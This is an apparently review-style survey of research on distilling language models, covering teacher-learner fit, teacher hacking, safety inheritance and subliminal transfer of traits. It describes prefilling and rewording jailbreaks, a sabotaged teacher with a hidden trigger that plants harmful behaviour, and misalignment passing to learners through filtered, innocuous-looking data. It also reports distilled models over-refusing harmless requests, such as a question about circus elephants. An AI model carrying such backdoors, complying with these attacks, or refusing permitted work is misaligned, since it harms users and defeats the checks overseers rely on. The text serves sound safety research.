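Li and colleagues found that a strong teacher may teach a learner almost nothing, and they identified two conditions for success. The first is that the teacher and learner reason in compatible ways. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar test scores. One was Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, and the other was the 4B base model after reinforcement learning. The learner did consistently better with the second teacher, whose most likely tokens initially overlapped more with the learner's. The overlaps later became similar, but the difference in accuracy remained.

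The teacher must also have something new to offer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the learner, the 7-billion-parameter model from the same training pipeline helped little. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a version of that teacher with further reinforcement learning, helped much more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the larger DeepSeek model likewise raised the same learner's average only from 29.6% to 30.2%, while JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the learner improved by reinforcement learning, raised it to 42.0%.

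Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the learner. When its earlier version taught it, it lost almost all its gains from reinforcement learning. When the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model taught it, it picked up that model's way of reasoning but fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

It is not clear why the larger DeepSeek model teaches so badly. One possible reason is its small lead on the learner's text. But when it scored a right answer and a wrong one, it gave the right one the higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suggest that its scores for individual tokens may partly cancel out when training combines them, though they have not tested this.

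Incompatible reasoning is easier to fix. Distillation worked much better after Li and colleagues fine-tuned the learner on 200,000 of the teacher's answers. The fine-tuned learner also had more training overall, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Should one model write the examples and give the scores?

Wu, Han and Cai (2026) argue in *Lightning OPD* that a learner should be fine-tuned on answers from the same teacher model that later scores it. They tested this using QwQ-32B and a Qwen3 model in both roles. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

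| Learner | Model that wrote the examples | Same model scores | Other model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | QwQ-32B | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-32B | 68.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 65.0% |

Keeping the same teacher was better in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 3.7 points. The test has only 30 problems, so the consistent direction is more convincing than the size of any one gap. The choice matters more in Wu and colleagues' lower-compute version of the method, which collects the learner's answers and the teacher's scores once, before training. In that version, changing the teacher lowered scores by up to 6.8 points. Keeping the same teacher isn't strictly required, since Thinking Machines used QwQ-32B's examples with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and still gained 10 points.

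*Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) attributes misleading teacher scores to differences in style. A new teacher may give a token a low probability because the reasoning is wrong, or only because the teacher would have worded or laid out the step differently. Differences in style recur across unrelated answers, so the method estimates their effect from other answers and subtracts it from the scores. With mismatched teachers, this raised two learners' average accuracy by 3.1 and 1.0 points in mathematics, and by 1.4 points each in programming.

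### Dropping answers where score and outcome disagree

If a program can check the final answer, the result offers a test of the teacher's scores. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, introduced a filter based on this in August 2026. For an answer of $n$ tokens, they take the average score

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{learner}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})} .$$

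A positive $G$ means training would, on the whole, make the answer more likely, and a negative $G$ means it would make the answer less likely. The filter drops correct answers with a negative $G$ and wrong answers with a positive one. It needs no extra answers or teacher scores, and in one training run it increased the time only from 4.38 to 4.48 hours.

| Learner and task | Standard distillation | With the filter |
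|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, programming | 55.0% | 59.0% |

The filter dropped 49% of the answers from Qwen3-8B-Base and 68% of those from the DeepSeek model. $G$ tends to be negative whenever the two models differ, so these figures don't measure how often the teacher was wrong. For example, if the learner chooses evenly between two equally good phrasings and the teacher prefers one by 90% to 10%, the scores are +0.59 and −1.61. They average −0.51, although neither phrasing is a mistake.

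In the Qwen experiment, 94% of all answers had a negative $G$. At most 6% can have been wrong answers with a positive $G$, so nearly nine in ten of the dropped answers must have been correct. The filter therefore mostly stops distillation from making correct answers less likely, and only occasionally stops it from making wrong answers more likely. The rare cases still matter, because dropping only the wrong answers with a positive $G$ raised accuracy from 44.3% to 45.8%, while dropping only the correct answers with a negative $G$ raised it to 45.3%.

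The answers left for training were therefore mostly wrong, which fits poorly with the losses Yang and colleagues saw when they trained on failures. Gan and colleagues used different learners, and their teachers had practised for reward, so the two results may not conflict. Together they suggest that wrong answers can be useful for training when the teacher scores them low. The filter can't help with tasks where nobody can check the outcome.

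### Teacher hacking

A teacher usually stands in for something else, such as correct answers or the judgement of good human writers. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines *teacher hacking* as when a learner keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from what the teacher stands in for. This resembles reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

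A teacher stands in for a target that is normally hard to measure, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as that target and called it the *oracle*. They first trained the teacher and the learner, both smaller T5 models, on a limited set of the oracle's answers. They then trained the learner to match the teacher on summarising, translation or following instructions, while measuring the learner's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts kept out of training.

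When the learner trained on the same fixed set of teacher answers for up to 50 passes, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the learner would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts. The rise did not appear in the first one to three passes, or when either the teacher or the learner wrote fresh answers for each pass.

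Fresh answers probably help because the learner can't keep fitting the peculiarities of one fixed sample. To get closer to the teacher, it has to match the teacher over a wide range of text, and the teacher resembles the oracle over most of that range. Tiapkin and colleagues identify diversity as the key factor. Using several answers to each prompt reduced hacking, but when the total number of answers was fixed, hacking was worse if they covered fewer prompts.

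That also explains how a learner can fall into loops even though it keeps writing fresh answers. Those answers provide varied training data only while the learner's writing stays varied, and by the end of Yu and colleagues' experiment almost half of its answers contained loops. Fresh data also can't remove the teacher's own errors, because a learner that matched its teacher perfectly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is.

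### A harmful answer already under way

These experiments cover mathematics, programming and ordinary language tasks, but the same gap can affect safety. Suppose a teacher refuses 99% of harmful requests in its opening sentence. It almost never writes a harmful answer, so tests of its own answers reveal very little about what it would do halfway through one. A learner that refuses less often may write many harmful answers, and the teacher has to score them to the end.

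The teacher would heavily penalise the opening words of a compliant answer, which might be enough to teach the learner to refuse. But if the learner has already written three steps of the instructions, the teacher may treat the fourth as the natural continuation, as it did with 209. If the teacher is less likely than the learner to stop there, training on its scores makes the learner less likely to stop.

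Good results on ordinary safety tests would not show that a teacher can be trusted in states only the learner reaches. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately sabotaged teacher and training prompts that contained a hidden trigger. The learner became better at refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent, but it also learned harmful behaviour that appeared when the trigger was present. A teacher can also behave differently in text it rarely writes without a planted trigger, though the experiment does not show how often that happens.

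Zhang and colleagues' handover test would directly measure whether the teacher can be trusted in states only the learner reaches if success meant stopping safely rather than answering correctly. Researchers would cut off the learner's harmful answers at several points, let the teacher continue, and count how often it stopped safely. They would need to repeat the test during training because the learner's answers change as it learns.

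## Does a safe teacher produce a safe learner?

A safe teacher can produce a safe learner, but the learner's results on safety tests don't show whether its safety will last. The most direct evidence comes from Shang and colleagues, who used one small language model to make another safer. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, became safe during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Its developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safe ones and turned the worst into refusals and educational articles. The learner, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the same size but had standard pretraining.

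### Safety from pretraining

For on-policy distillation, the learner wrote responses of up to 256 tokens to prompts from the teacher's safety texts. It also learned to imitate ordinary examples of following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the learner and several comparison models on harmless school mathematics. The table gives attack success rates averaged over four sets of harmful requests and average scores on four tests of general ability.

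| Model | Attack success before maths | Attack success after maths | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Learner with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Learner, off-policy distillation from that teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Learner, on-policy distillation from that teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Learner, on-policy distillation from a teacher made safe after pretraining | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

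The first row is for SafeLM after instruction training, whereas the model that did the teaching was the version before it.

After the models were trained on mathematics, only on-policy distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher beat ordinary safety training. That learner had the lowest attack success rate of the four on every set of requests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Neither the on-policy method nor the safety-pretrained teacher was enough by itself, since on-policy distillation from the other teacher failed and so did training on the safety-pretrained teacher's texts. However, the off-policy version also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training on the learner's own states from that of the divergence.

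The teacher is a weak model that scored 26.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%. Such a model might fail to write usable harmful instructions even when it complies with a request for them, which could make it look safer than it is. Weakness can't explain the learner's result, because the learner kept its general ability.

This experiment tests the third meaning of inherited safety, whether a habit survives further training. The habit partly survived. The success rate of attacks on the learner rose by 5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the teacher. The experiment covers only one teacher because few safety-pretrained models exist.

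### Why the learners looked alike at first

Before the mathematics training, the off-policy learner seemed almost as safe as the teacher, but afterwards it was less safe than the learner with ordinary safety training. All the models had trained on the same examples of refusing harmful requests, and the tests used similar requests. Attack success rates before the mathematics training were between 0.16% and 2.58%, which left little room for a difference to show.

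A model that refuses in its first sentence never reaches the states that follow a harmful opening. Mathematics training may weaken this early refusal, and the safety of the response then depends on what the model does in those states.

Some measurements by Shang and colleagues fit this explanation. They looked at points where the original SmolLM2 had written a harmful word while continuing a harmful text. On-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words almost as much as safety pretraining had, while ordinary safety training had little effect. But they show only five words, which they picked because both the teacher and the on-policy learner strongly suppressed them, so the measurements illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

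In one of their examples, the learner was asked for tools to collect email addresses from websites. At training step 250, it apologised but then gave information about such tools. By step 500, it refused without recommending any.

### Larger learners and harmful training data

Shang and colleagues also used the same small teacher with two larger Llama models, which split text into tokens differently from the teacher. "Ammonium", for example, is one token for the teacher and two for Llama. The researchers therefore grouped tokens that cover the same stretch of text before comparing probabilities. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose after the mathematics training.

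| Learner | Ordinary safety training | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.2 | 11.4 |

Distillation removed more than half of the rise for SmolLM2 but less than a third for the largest learner. On one of the four sets of requests, the largest learner ended up slightly less safe than with ordinary safety training. Aligning the tokens was essential. When the researchers paired them by position instead, the 3B learner's final attack success rate was 23.6%, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training.

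The benefit also shrinks when the later training data are harmful. In a separate test on 500 unsafe questions, the researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers. With no harmful data, the distilled SmolLM2 had an attack success rate of 21.4%, compared with 38.4% after ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards there was no real difference. The teacher's rate at 20% was only 23.2%. The learner had therefore inherited some protection against accidental damage, but little against deliberate attempts to remove its safety.

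(The 21.4% is four times the 5.16% in the first table, although both are for the same learner after the same mathematics training. The questions and the automatic judge were different, so absolute rates from different tests are not comparable.)

The protection did carry over to a model that handles images. The text-only teacher supervised a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that had already received safety training. After further training on harmless science questions, the distilled model complied with 8.8% of harmful requests, compared with 33.3% for the model with safety training alone.

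### Copying a teacher's reasoning about safety

In *deliberative alignment*, the teacher, a reasoning model, receives a request and the relevant part of a written safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A filter discards unsafe answers. The learner is trained to copy the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy, so this is behaviour cloning on states the teacher chose. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tests the method with seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six learners of 0.5 to 14 billion.

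Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but neither a teacher's size nor its capability reliably predicted how safe its learners became. The filter may partly explain this, because it removes a weak teacher's unsafe answers, so all the learners copy answers that passed the same check. The differences between learners remained after reinforcement learning. A teacher's size did affect its learners' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter learner lost about half its score on general tests when it copied the smallest teacher's reasoning.

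The learners' unsafe answers seem to be left over from before their safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each request, and for many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe. In the unsafe answers, the learner's internal activity was closer to that of the same model before safety training. Choosing the answer least like the earlier model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests, but reduced general ability somewhat. Choosing the answer the learner was most certain of raised attack success by 46% to 87%.

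This suggests that the learner gained safe reasoning by copying the teacher but kept its old behaviour and sometimes returned to it. A single safe answer is therefore weak evidence that the learner will answer safely consistently.

These tests cover the first meaning of inherited safety and part of the second, since they include plain harmful requests and attempts to trick the model. In one small test, another model kept rewording a harmful request to get the learner to comply. Deliberative alignment cut the success rate of this attack from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter learner, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter one. The two learners had different teachers, so the gap may not be due to size. The reinforcement learning in this study rewarded safe answers, so the study doesn't show whether safety survives training for another goal.

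### The same model with safety instructions

*Safety self-distillation* works like the self-distillation used for mathematics, except that the teacher sees safety instructions instead of a worked solution. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called OPSA. Its teacher gets an instruction to refuse when a request is harmful and a different instruction to help when it is harmless.

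Fu and colleagues chose the instruction to refuse by comparing how often each of 30 candidates turned an unsafe answer from the teacher into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In all three models, the higher the instruction's success rate with the teacher, the safer the learner became. If the choice of instruction made no difference, the chance of getting that order in all three models would be 1 in 216.

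The "safety tax" in their title is the loss of reasoning ability that often accompanies safety training. They compared OPSA with two methods in which the learner copies safe answers. In SafeChain, the answers come from a 70-billion-parameter model. In ThinkSafe, the learner wrote them itself when told to refuse. The figures below are averages over five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

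| Safety training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Copying a larger model (SafeChain) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Copying its own safe answers (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation (OPSA) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

OPSA lost 0.4 points on reasoning, compared with 3.5 for ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the teacher and learner disagree, which is mostly in the first ten tokens and on words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". On-policy distillation changes little where the two already agree, while copying trains every token of the answer equally.

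*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports OPSA's gain in safety more strongly than its ability to preserve reasoning. The study ran OPSA and ThinkSafe with their original code on three models and a different set of tests. OPSA's learners were safer than ThinkSafe's on all three models. But OPSA lowered one model's reasoning score from 62.8% to 59.9%, and its reasoning scores were slightly lower than ThinkSafe's on two of the three. The size of the reasoning loss therefore depends on the model and the tests.

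### When the attacker writes the first words

Fu and colleagues include a good test of the second meaning, safe behaviour in unfamiliar states. In a *prefilling* attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. A model that refuses harmful requests would rarely reach this state on its own.

Before safety training, these attacks succeeded between 13% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. They succeeded 0% to 3.6% of the time after OPSA and 0.2% to 14.3% after ThinkSafe, and the rate was lower with OPSA on all five models. Training on the learner's own answers probably helps because early in training those answers include harmful openings, and the teacher scores what follows them.

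Other attacks were harder to stop. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against the attack that keeps rewording a request. Average success rates can also understate the risk from an attacker who can try many attacks. For Qwen3-8B, attacks written by people succeeded only 0.7% of the time after OPSA, but at least one of them worked for 61.6% of the harmful tasks.

### A learner safer than its teacher

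A self-distilled learner can outperform its teacher. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a written safety policy as the teacher's instructions and had another model invent requests that violate it. Training focused on requests where the policy changed the model's behaviour most.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 31.5% without the policy and 19.3% with the policy in the prompt, which is in effect the teacher's rate. The learner's rate was 7.0%, even though its prompt no longer included the policy. The three rates fell in the same order for two other models.

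Most of the learner's advantage came from requests disguised to trick the model, where the policy in the prompt often failed. The learner may have picked up a general habit of refusing by training on requests the teacher handled well, and then applied it to requests the teacher didn't handle well. If so, the teacher needs to be reliable on the training requests, but not on every request the learner will receive.

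Training a model to copy safe answers written by another model gave an attack success rate of 8.0%, close to the 7.0% from self-distillation. As in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, on-policy and off-policy training gave similar results on a safety test straight after training. But copying lowered the average score on three tests of general ability from 43.8% to 38.0%, while self-distillation raised it slightly.

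None of this shows that self-distilled safety lasts. The main experiments on OPSA and PolicyAlign stop when safety training ends, so they do not test the third meaning. The last row of the first table gives some reason to doubt that it lasts. In that experiment, the learner also trained on its own texts under a teacher that had not been safe since pretraining, and its safety wore off as fast as with ordinary safety training.

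### An over-cautious teacher

A teacher given safety instructions can make a learner safer but less helpful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a written set of safety principles, or "constitution", to a model that handles images, then used that model to teach a copy that had no constitution. A judge compared the learner's answers with the original model's, so a score of 50 means no change. On one set of sensitive requests, the learner scored 64.5 for safety and 25 for helpfulness.

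After distillation, the answers were shorter and more alike, and more of them were refusals. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why experts consider them abusive. The distilled model declined to help, called the training cruel and offered to discuss elephant welfare.

Wen and colleagues found very little overlap in wording between the constitution and the answers, so the learner wasn't reciting it. They trace the collapse to the teacher's short, cautious answers once it had the constitution. Reverse KL then worsened the collapse by discouraging the learner from giving the explanations that the teacher now left out. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain restored helpfulness to 45.9, but safety fell back to 50.8.

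Similarly, models that learn from a teacher who can see the solution come to express less doubt, because that teacher had no need to hesitate. The teacher here had little reason to explain. In both cases the learner copied a side effect of the teacher's extra information along with its benefit.

Their remedy, COPSD, retrains the teacher before it trains the learner. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher is trained on two kinds of answer. The first is the original model's own answers to ordinary requests, which preserve its usual style. The second is safe answers from stronger models, reworded by the original model and chosen to match its usual lengths. A learner trained by this teacher scored 77.8 for safety and 81.3 for helpfulness in the same comparison.

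Leaving the original model's own answers out of the teacher's training did not harm safety, but it lowered the learner's score on a visual mathematics test from 72.7% to 64.6%. Training the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two lowered the learner's safety score from 77.8 to 55.7.

But the learner from the retrained teacher did worse on VLGuard, another safety test. It was safe 81.1% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the learner from the uncorrected teacher. The retraining also used stronger models, so the gains don't come from self-distillation alone.

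OPSA did not collapse in this way, perhaps because its teacher had a separate instruction to be helpful and its training mixed both directions of KL. But its learners refused about ten times as many harmless requests as the original models did. A test that counts only harmful answers would not detect these added refusals.

### How far into an answer can the teacher still help?

Liu and colleagues ran the handover test for safety. The learner began answering a harmful request, and the teacher, with its safety instructions, took over partway. The *rescue rate*, the share of these answers that ended safely, fell sharply as the learner's part grew longer, much as accuracy did in mathematics.

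The EOPSA method uses the rescue rate to decide how much the learner should write in training. It sets the limit at 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, choosing the longest at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of answers. Training began with a limit of 128 tokens, and by step 50 the learner's openings were safe enough to allow 1,024.

The adjustable limit helped modestly, giving an average defence rate (the share of harmful requests the model withstood) of 86.1%, compared with 82.8% for a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens and 85.1% for the best fixed limit. EOPSA's second change helped more. It restricts training to tokens where the teacher and learner differ on safety, such as a turn from helping to refusing, and ignores differences of style. With both changes, the defence rate reached 91.2% while training used about 2% of the tokens, and the model whose reasoning score had fallen to 59.9% under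 OPSA scored 61.7%.

The falling rescue rate can be consistent with OPSA's success against prefilling because the two tests differ. A prefilled opening is usually short, while the rescue rate fell most after long harmful passages. The rescue test also measures the teacher rather than the trained learner, which can do better than its teacher. Neither test shows what a trained learner would do after a thousand tokens of harmful text.

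### Models distilled for reasoning alone

Many distilled models have had no such safety stage. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning smaller open models on answers from its reasoning model R1, mainly to pass on the ability to reason. Copying R1's answers did not make these models safe. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 73.3% of harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter version to 54.8%. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter version withstood only 45.2% of harmful requests.

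Distillation may not have made the R1-Distill models unsafe. Pathmanathan and Huang list the starting models, several of which were base models without the usual training to refuse. Neither set of tests includes those starting models or R1 itself, so the figures can't show whether the distilled models lost safety, never had it or failed to acquire it from R1. Size and family matter too. Qwen3-0.6B, which is not an R1-Distill model, gave harmful answers 65.9% of the time.

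Shang and colleagues cite two studies in which copying an aligned teacher's answers could leave the learner less safe. Fu and colleagues report one such case in their comparison, with measurements before and after. Copying the 70-billion-parameter model's answers made four of their five learners safer, but the fifth, Qwen3-8B, went from 27.3% harmful answers to 34.0%. It had initially been the safest of the five, and the answers it copied were supposed to be examples of safe behaviour.

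## Which of the teacher's faults pass to the learner, and can filtering stop them?

Engineers who want a learner to pick up a teacher's skills without its faults usually filter the training data. They use another model to remove the teacher's answers that show the fault, then train the learner on the rest. Experiments since 2025 show that the remaining answers can often still pass on the fault. When the teacher and learner are copies of the same model, this can happen even through text that has no visible connection to the fault. Faults can also pass between unrelated models, apparently because the teacher's ordinary answers contain milder forms of the fault or related habits.

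### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write only number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any output that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning, although the training data never mentioned an animal.

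They call this *subliminal learning*, the passing of a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Preferences for other animals and for trees also passed to the learner, and traits passed when the teacher wrote computer code or worked solutions to mathematics problems. Misalignment passed too. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers kept only its correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but a learner trained on them still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while learners with aligned teachers did not.

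The traits do not seem to pass through clues that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits with language-model classifiers and by reading many examples, but neither method detected them reliably. Tests with different learners give better evidence. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preference for owls to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, whereas a hidden reference to owls should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model.

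The version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition slightly. The teacher and learner need either the same base model or base models that match in behaviour.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also prove that a learner tends to move towards its teacher whenever the two start with the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta_T$ the teacher's weights once it has the trait. If the change is small, the teacher's output on a prompt differs from the original model's by $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. The learner starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small gradient step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the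 teacher's. Its weights change by

$$\Delta_L = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta_T ,$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_L = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the prompt is about, and it is positive whenever the trait has changed the teacher's output on that prompt at all.

A model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how training on an unrelated task can pass a preference from teacher to learner. Suppose the model's preference for owls equals the first weight, and its output on number prompts equals the sum of the two. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight to 0.1, so its number output also becomes 0.1. The learner trains only on the teacher's number output. Both weights affect the sum equally, so both rise to 0.05. The learner now matches the teacher's number output and has half its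 preference for owls. If the preference instead equalled the first weight minus the second, the same training would leave the learner's preference at zero.

The proof covers only a single small step, so it doesn't estimate how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect over a full training run with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The learner trained without any images of digits, and only on teacher outputs other than the scores for the ten digit classes, but it still learned to classify digits.

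### A direction inside the model

The proof does not explain why a liking for cats passes on more easily than a liking for frogs. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on *steering vectors*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. They calculated the teacher's vector as

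$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$

where $h$ is the internal activity, $x$ is a prompt, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is an instruction such as "You love cats", and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction. The learner's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes to its internal activity on the same prompts.

As a learner trained on the teacher's numbers, its vector turned steadily towards the teacher's. For a learner trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Blank and colleagues prevented nearly all of the transfer by removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the instruction left in place. After training, undoing the learner's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference.

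The vectors also predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more a vector could shift the original model's stated preference, the more of that preference the learner usually acquired. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original Qwen2.5 model, and its learners did not acquire those preferences. The account also explains why different models rarely pass traits to each other. Adding a trait's vector to OLMo-3 made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait, so learning that vector would not help OLMo-3 predict Qwen's numbers.

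The account has several limits. In all three models tested, the transfer appeared only under low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, not when all the weights could change. It also needed an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent reached a similar training loss without passing on the preference. Blank and colleagues cite another group that got transfer with plain gradient descent, but they could not reproduce that result. The vector does not account for the whole effect. Also, most of their teachers got their traits from an instruction rather than from training.

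The traits can also disappear when the learner has a different system prompt in testing than in training, as happened in two studies cited in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). The owl experiments therefore show that filtering can fail completely, but not how often ordinary training meets the necessary conditions.

### Copying compared with distillation

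The owl experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared it with two kinds of distillation. They made misaligned teachers by fine-tuning ordinary models on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice. Each learner started as a copy of its teacher's original model. It then trained on harmless prompts from 29 subject areas, using supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, off-policy distillation on the same answers (forward KL over every possible next token), or on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

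For the first two, another model had removed any answer with a trace of misalignment, using stricter limits than the final test. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then gave coherent but misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers. The last column is for learners trained on prompts from MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | After varied harmless prompts | After mathematics prompts |
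|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The misaligned teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%, so filtered answers to harmless questions passed on most of the fault. On-policy distillation passed on a safe teacher's habits best in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, and it also passed on a misaligned teacher's habits better than copying did. The comparison with copying doesn't isolate the effect of the learner writing its own text, because the form of the teacher's signal changed too. Supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation both use the teacher's answers, so the 14-point gap between them probably comes from the extra information in the teacher's full probabilities.

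Suppose a patient asks about a missed pill. At some point in its answer, the teacher has a 70% chance of advising the patient to ask a pharmacist and a 30% chance of advising a dangerous double dose. If a filter removes the dangerous answers, a learner that copies the remaining ones is trained only to recommend asking a pharmacist. But a learner that matches the teacher's probabilities at that point is still trained to give the double dose a 30% chance, because the filter removes answers without changing the teacher's probabilities.

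### Filtering what the learner writes

Misalignment can pass from teacher to learner in on-policy distillation, even though the learner trains on none of the teacher's text. The learner may occasionally write a misaligned answer that the teacher then rewards. Askin and colleagues tested this explanation with Qwen3-14B by removing the learner's misaligned answers before each update. The filter kept 80% to 85% of the answers, and after three passes the learner was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

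The scoring rule suggests how safe answers could have this effect. If the learner has a 99% chance of recommending the pharmacist and the teacher has a 70% chance, the score for that choice is log(0.70/0.99), or about −0.35. Training on this score makes the safe choice less likely and leaves more probability for the double dose, even though the training data contained no dangerous answers.

The mathematics results raise a similar difficulty. Training on MATH used 7,500 problems per pass, compared with 1,200 for the varied prompts, but transferred much less misalignment. Still, every method left the learner giving misaligned answers at more than three times the original rate. Askin and colleagues also had misaligned teachers supply probabilities on the solutions that come with MATH, so that no misaligned model had written any of the text. Those learners gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the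 time, compared with 28.0% for learners trained on the teacher's own solutions.

Some of that rise may not come from the teacher, since Shang and colleagues found that training on harmless school mathematics can by itself weaken a model's safety. Comparing these learners with others that trained on the same solutions under an aligned teacher would separate the two effects most cleanly.

### The teacher sets the direction and the data the amount

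In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher influences the learner only through the text. In distillation, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities, and Askin and colleagues used this to test which of the two the learner follows. They made one Qwen3-14B model misaligned on medical tutoring and another misaligned on summarising sports texts. Each model then acted as teacher on its own answers and on the other's, with the same prompts throughout.

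| Teacher's fault | Fault of the model that wrote the answers | Misaligned on medical tutoring | Misaligned on medical advice | Misaligned on finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

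Changing the teacher made a difference of up to 60 points, compared with at most 5 for changing the author of the answers. When a misaligned medical tutor wrote the text but the teacher had the other fault, the learner was misaligned on only 5% of medical tutoring questions.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the data control how much of it reaches the learner. The misalignment spread more easily to the same task in a new subject, such as from medical to finance tutoring, than to a new task in the same subject.

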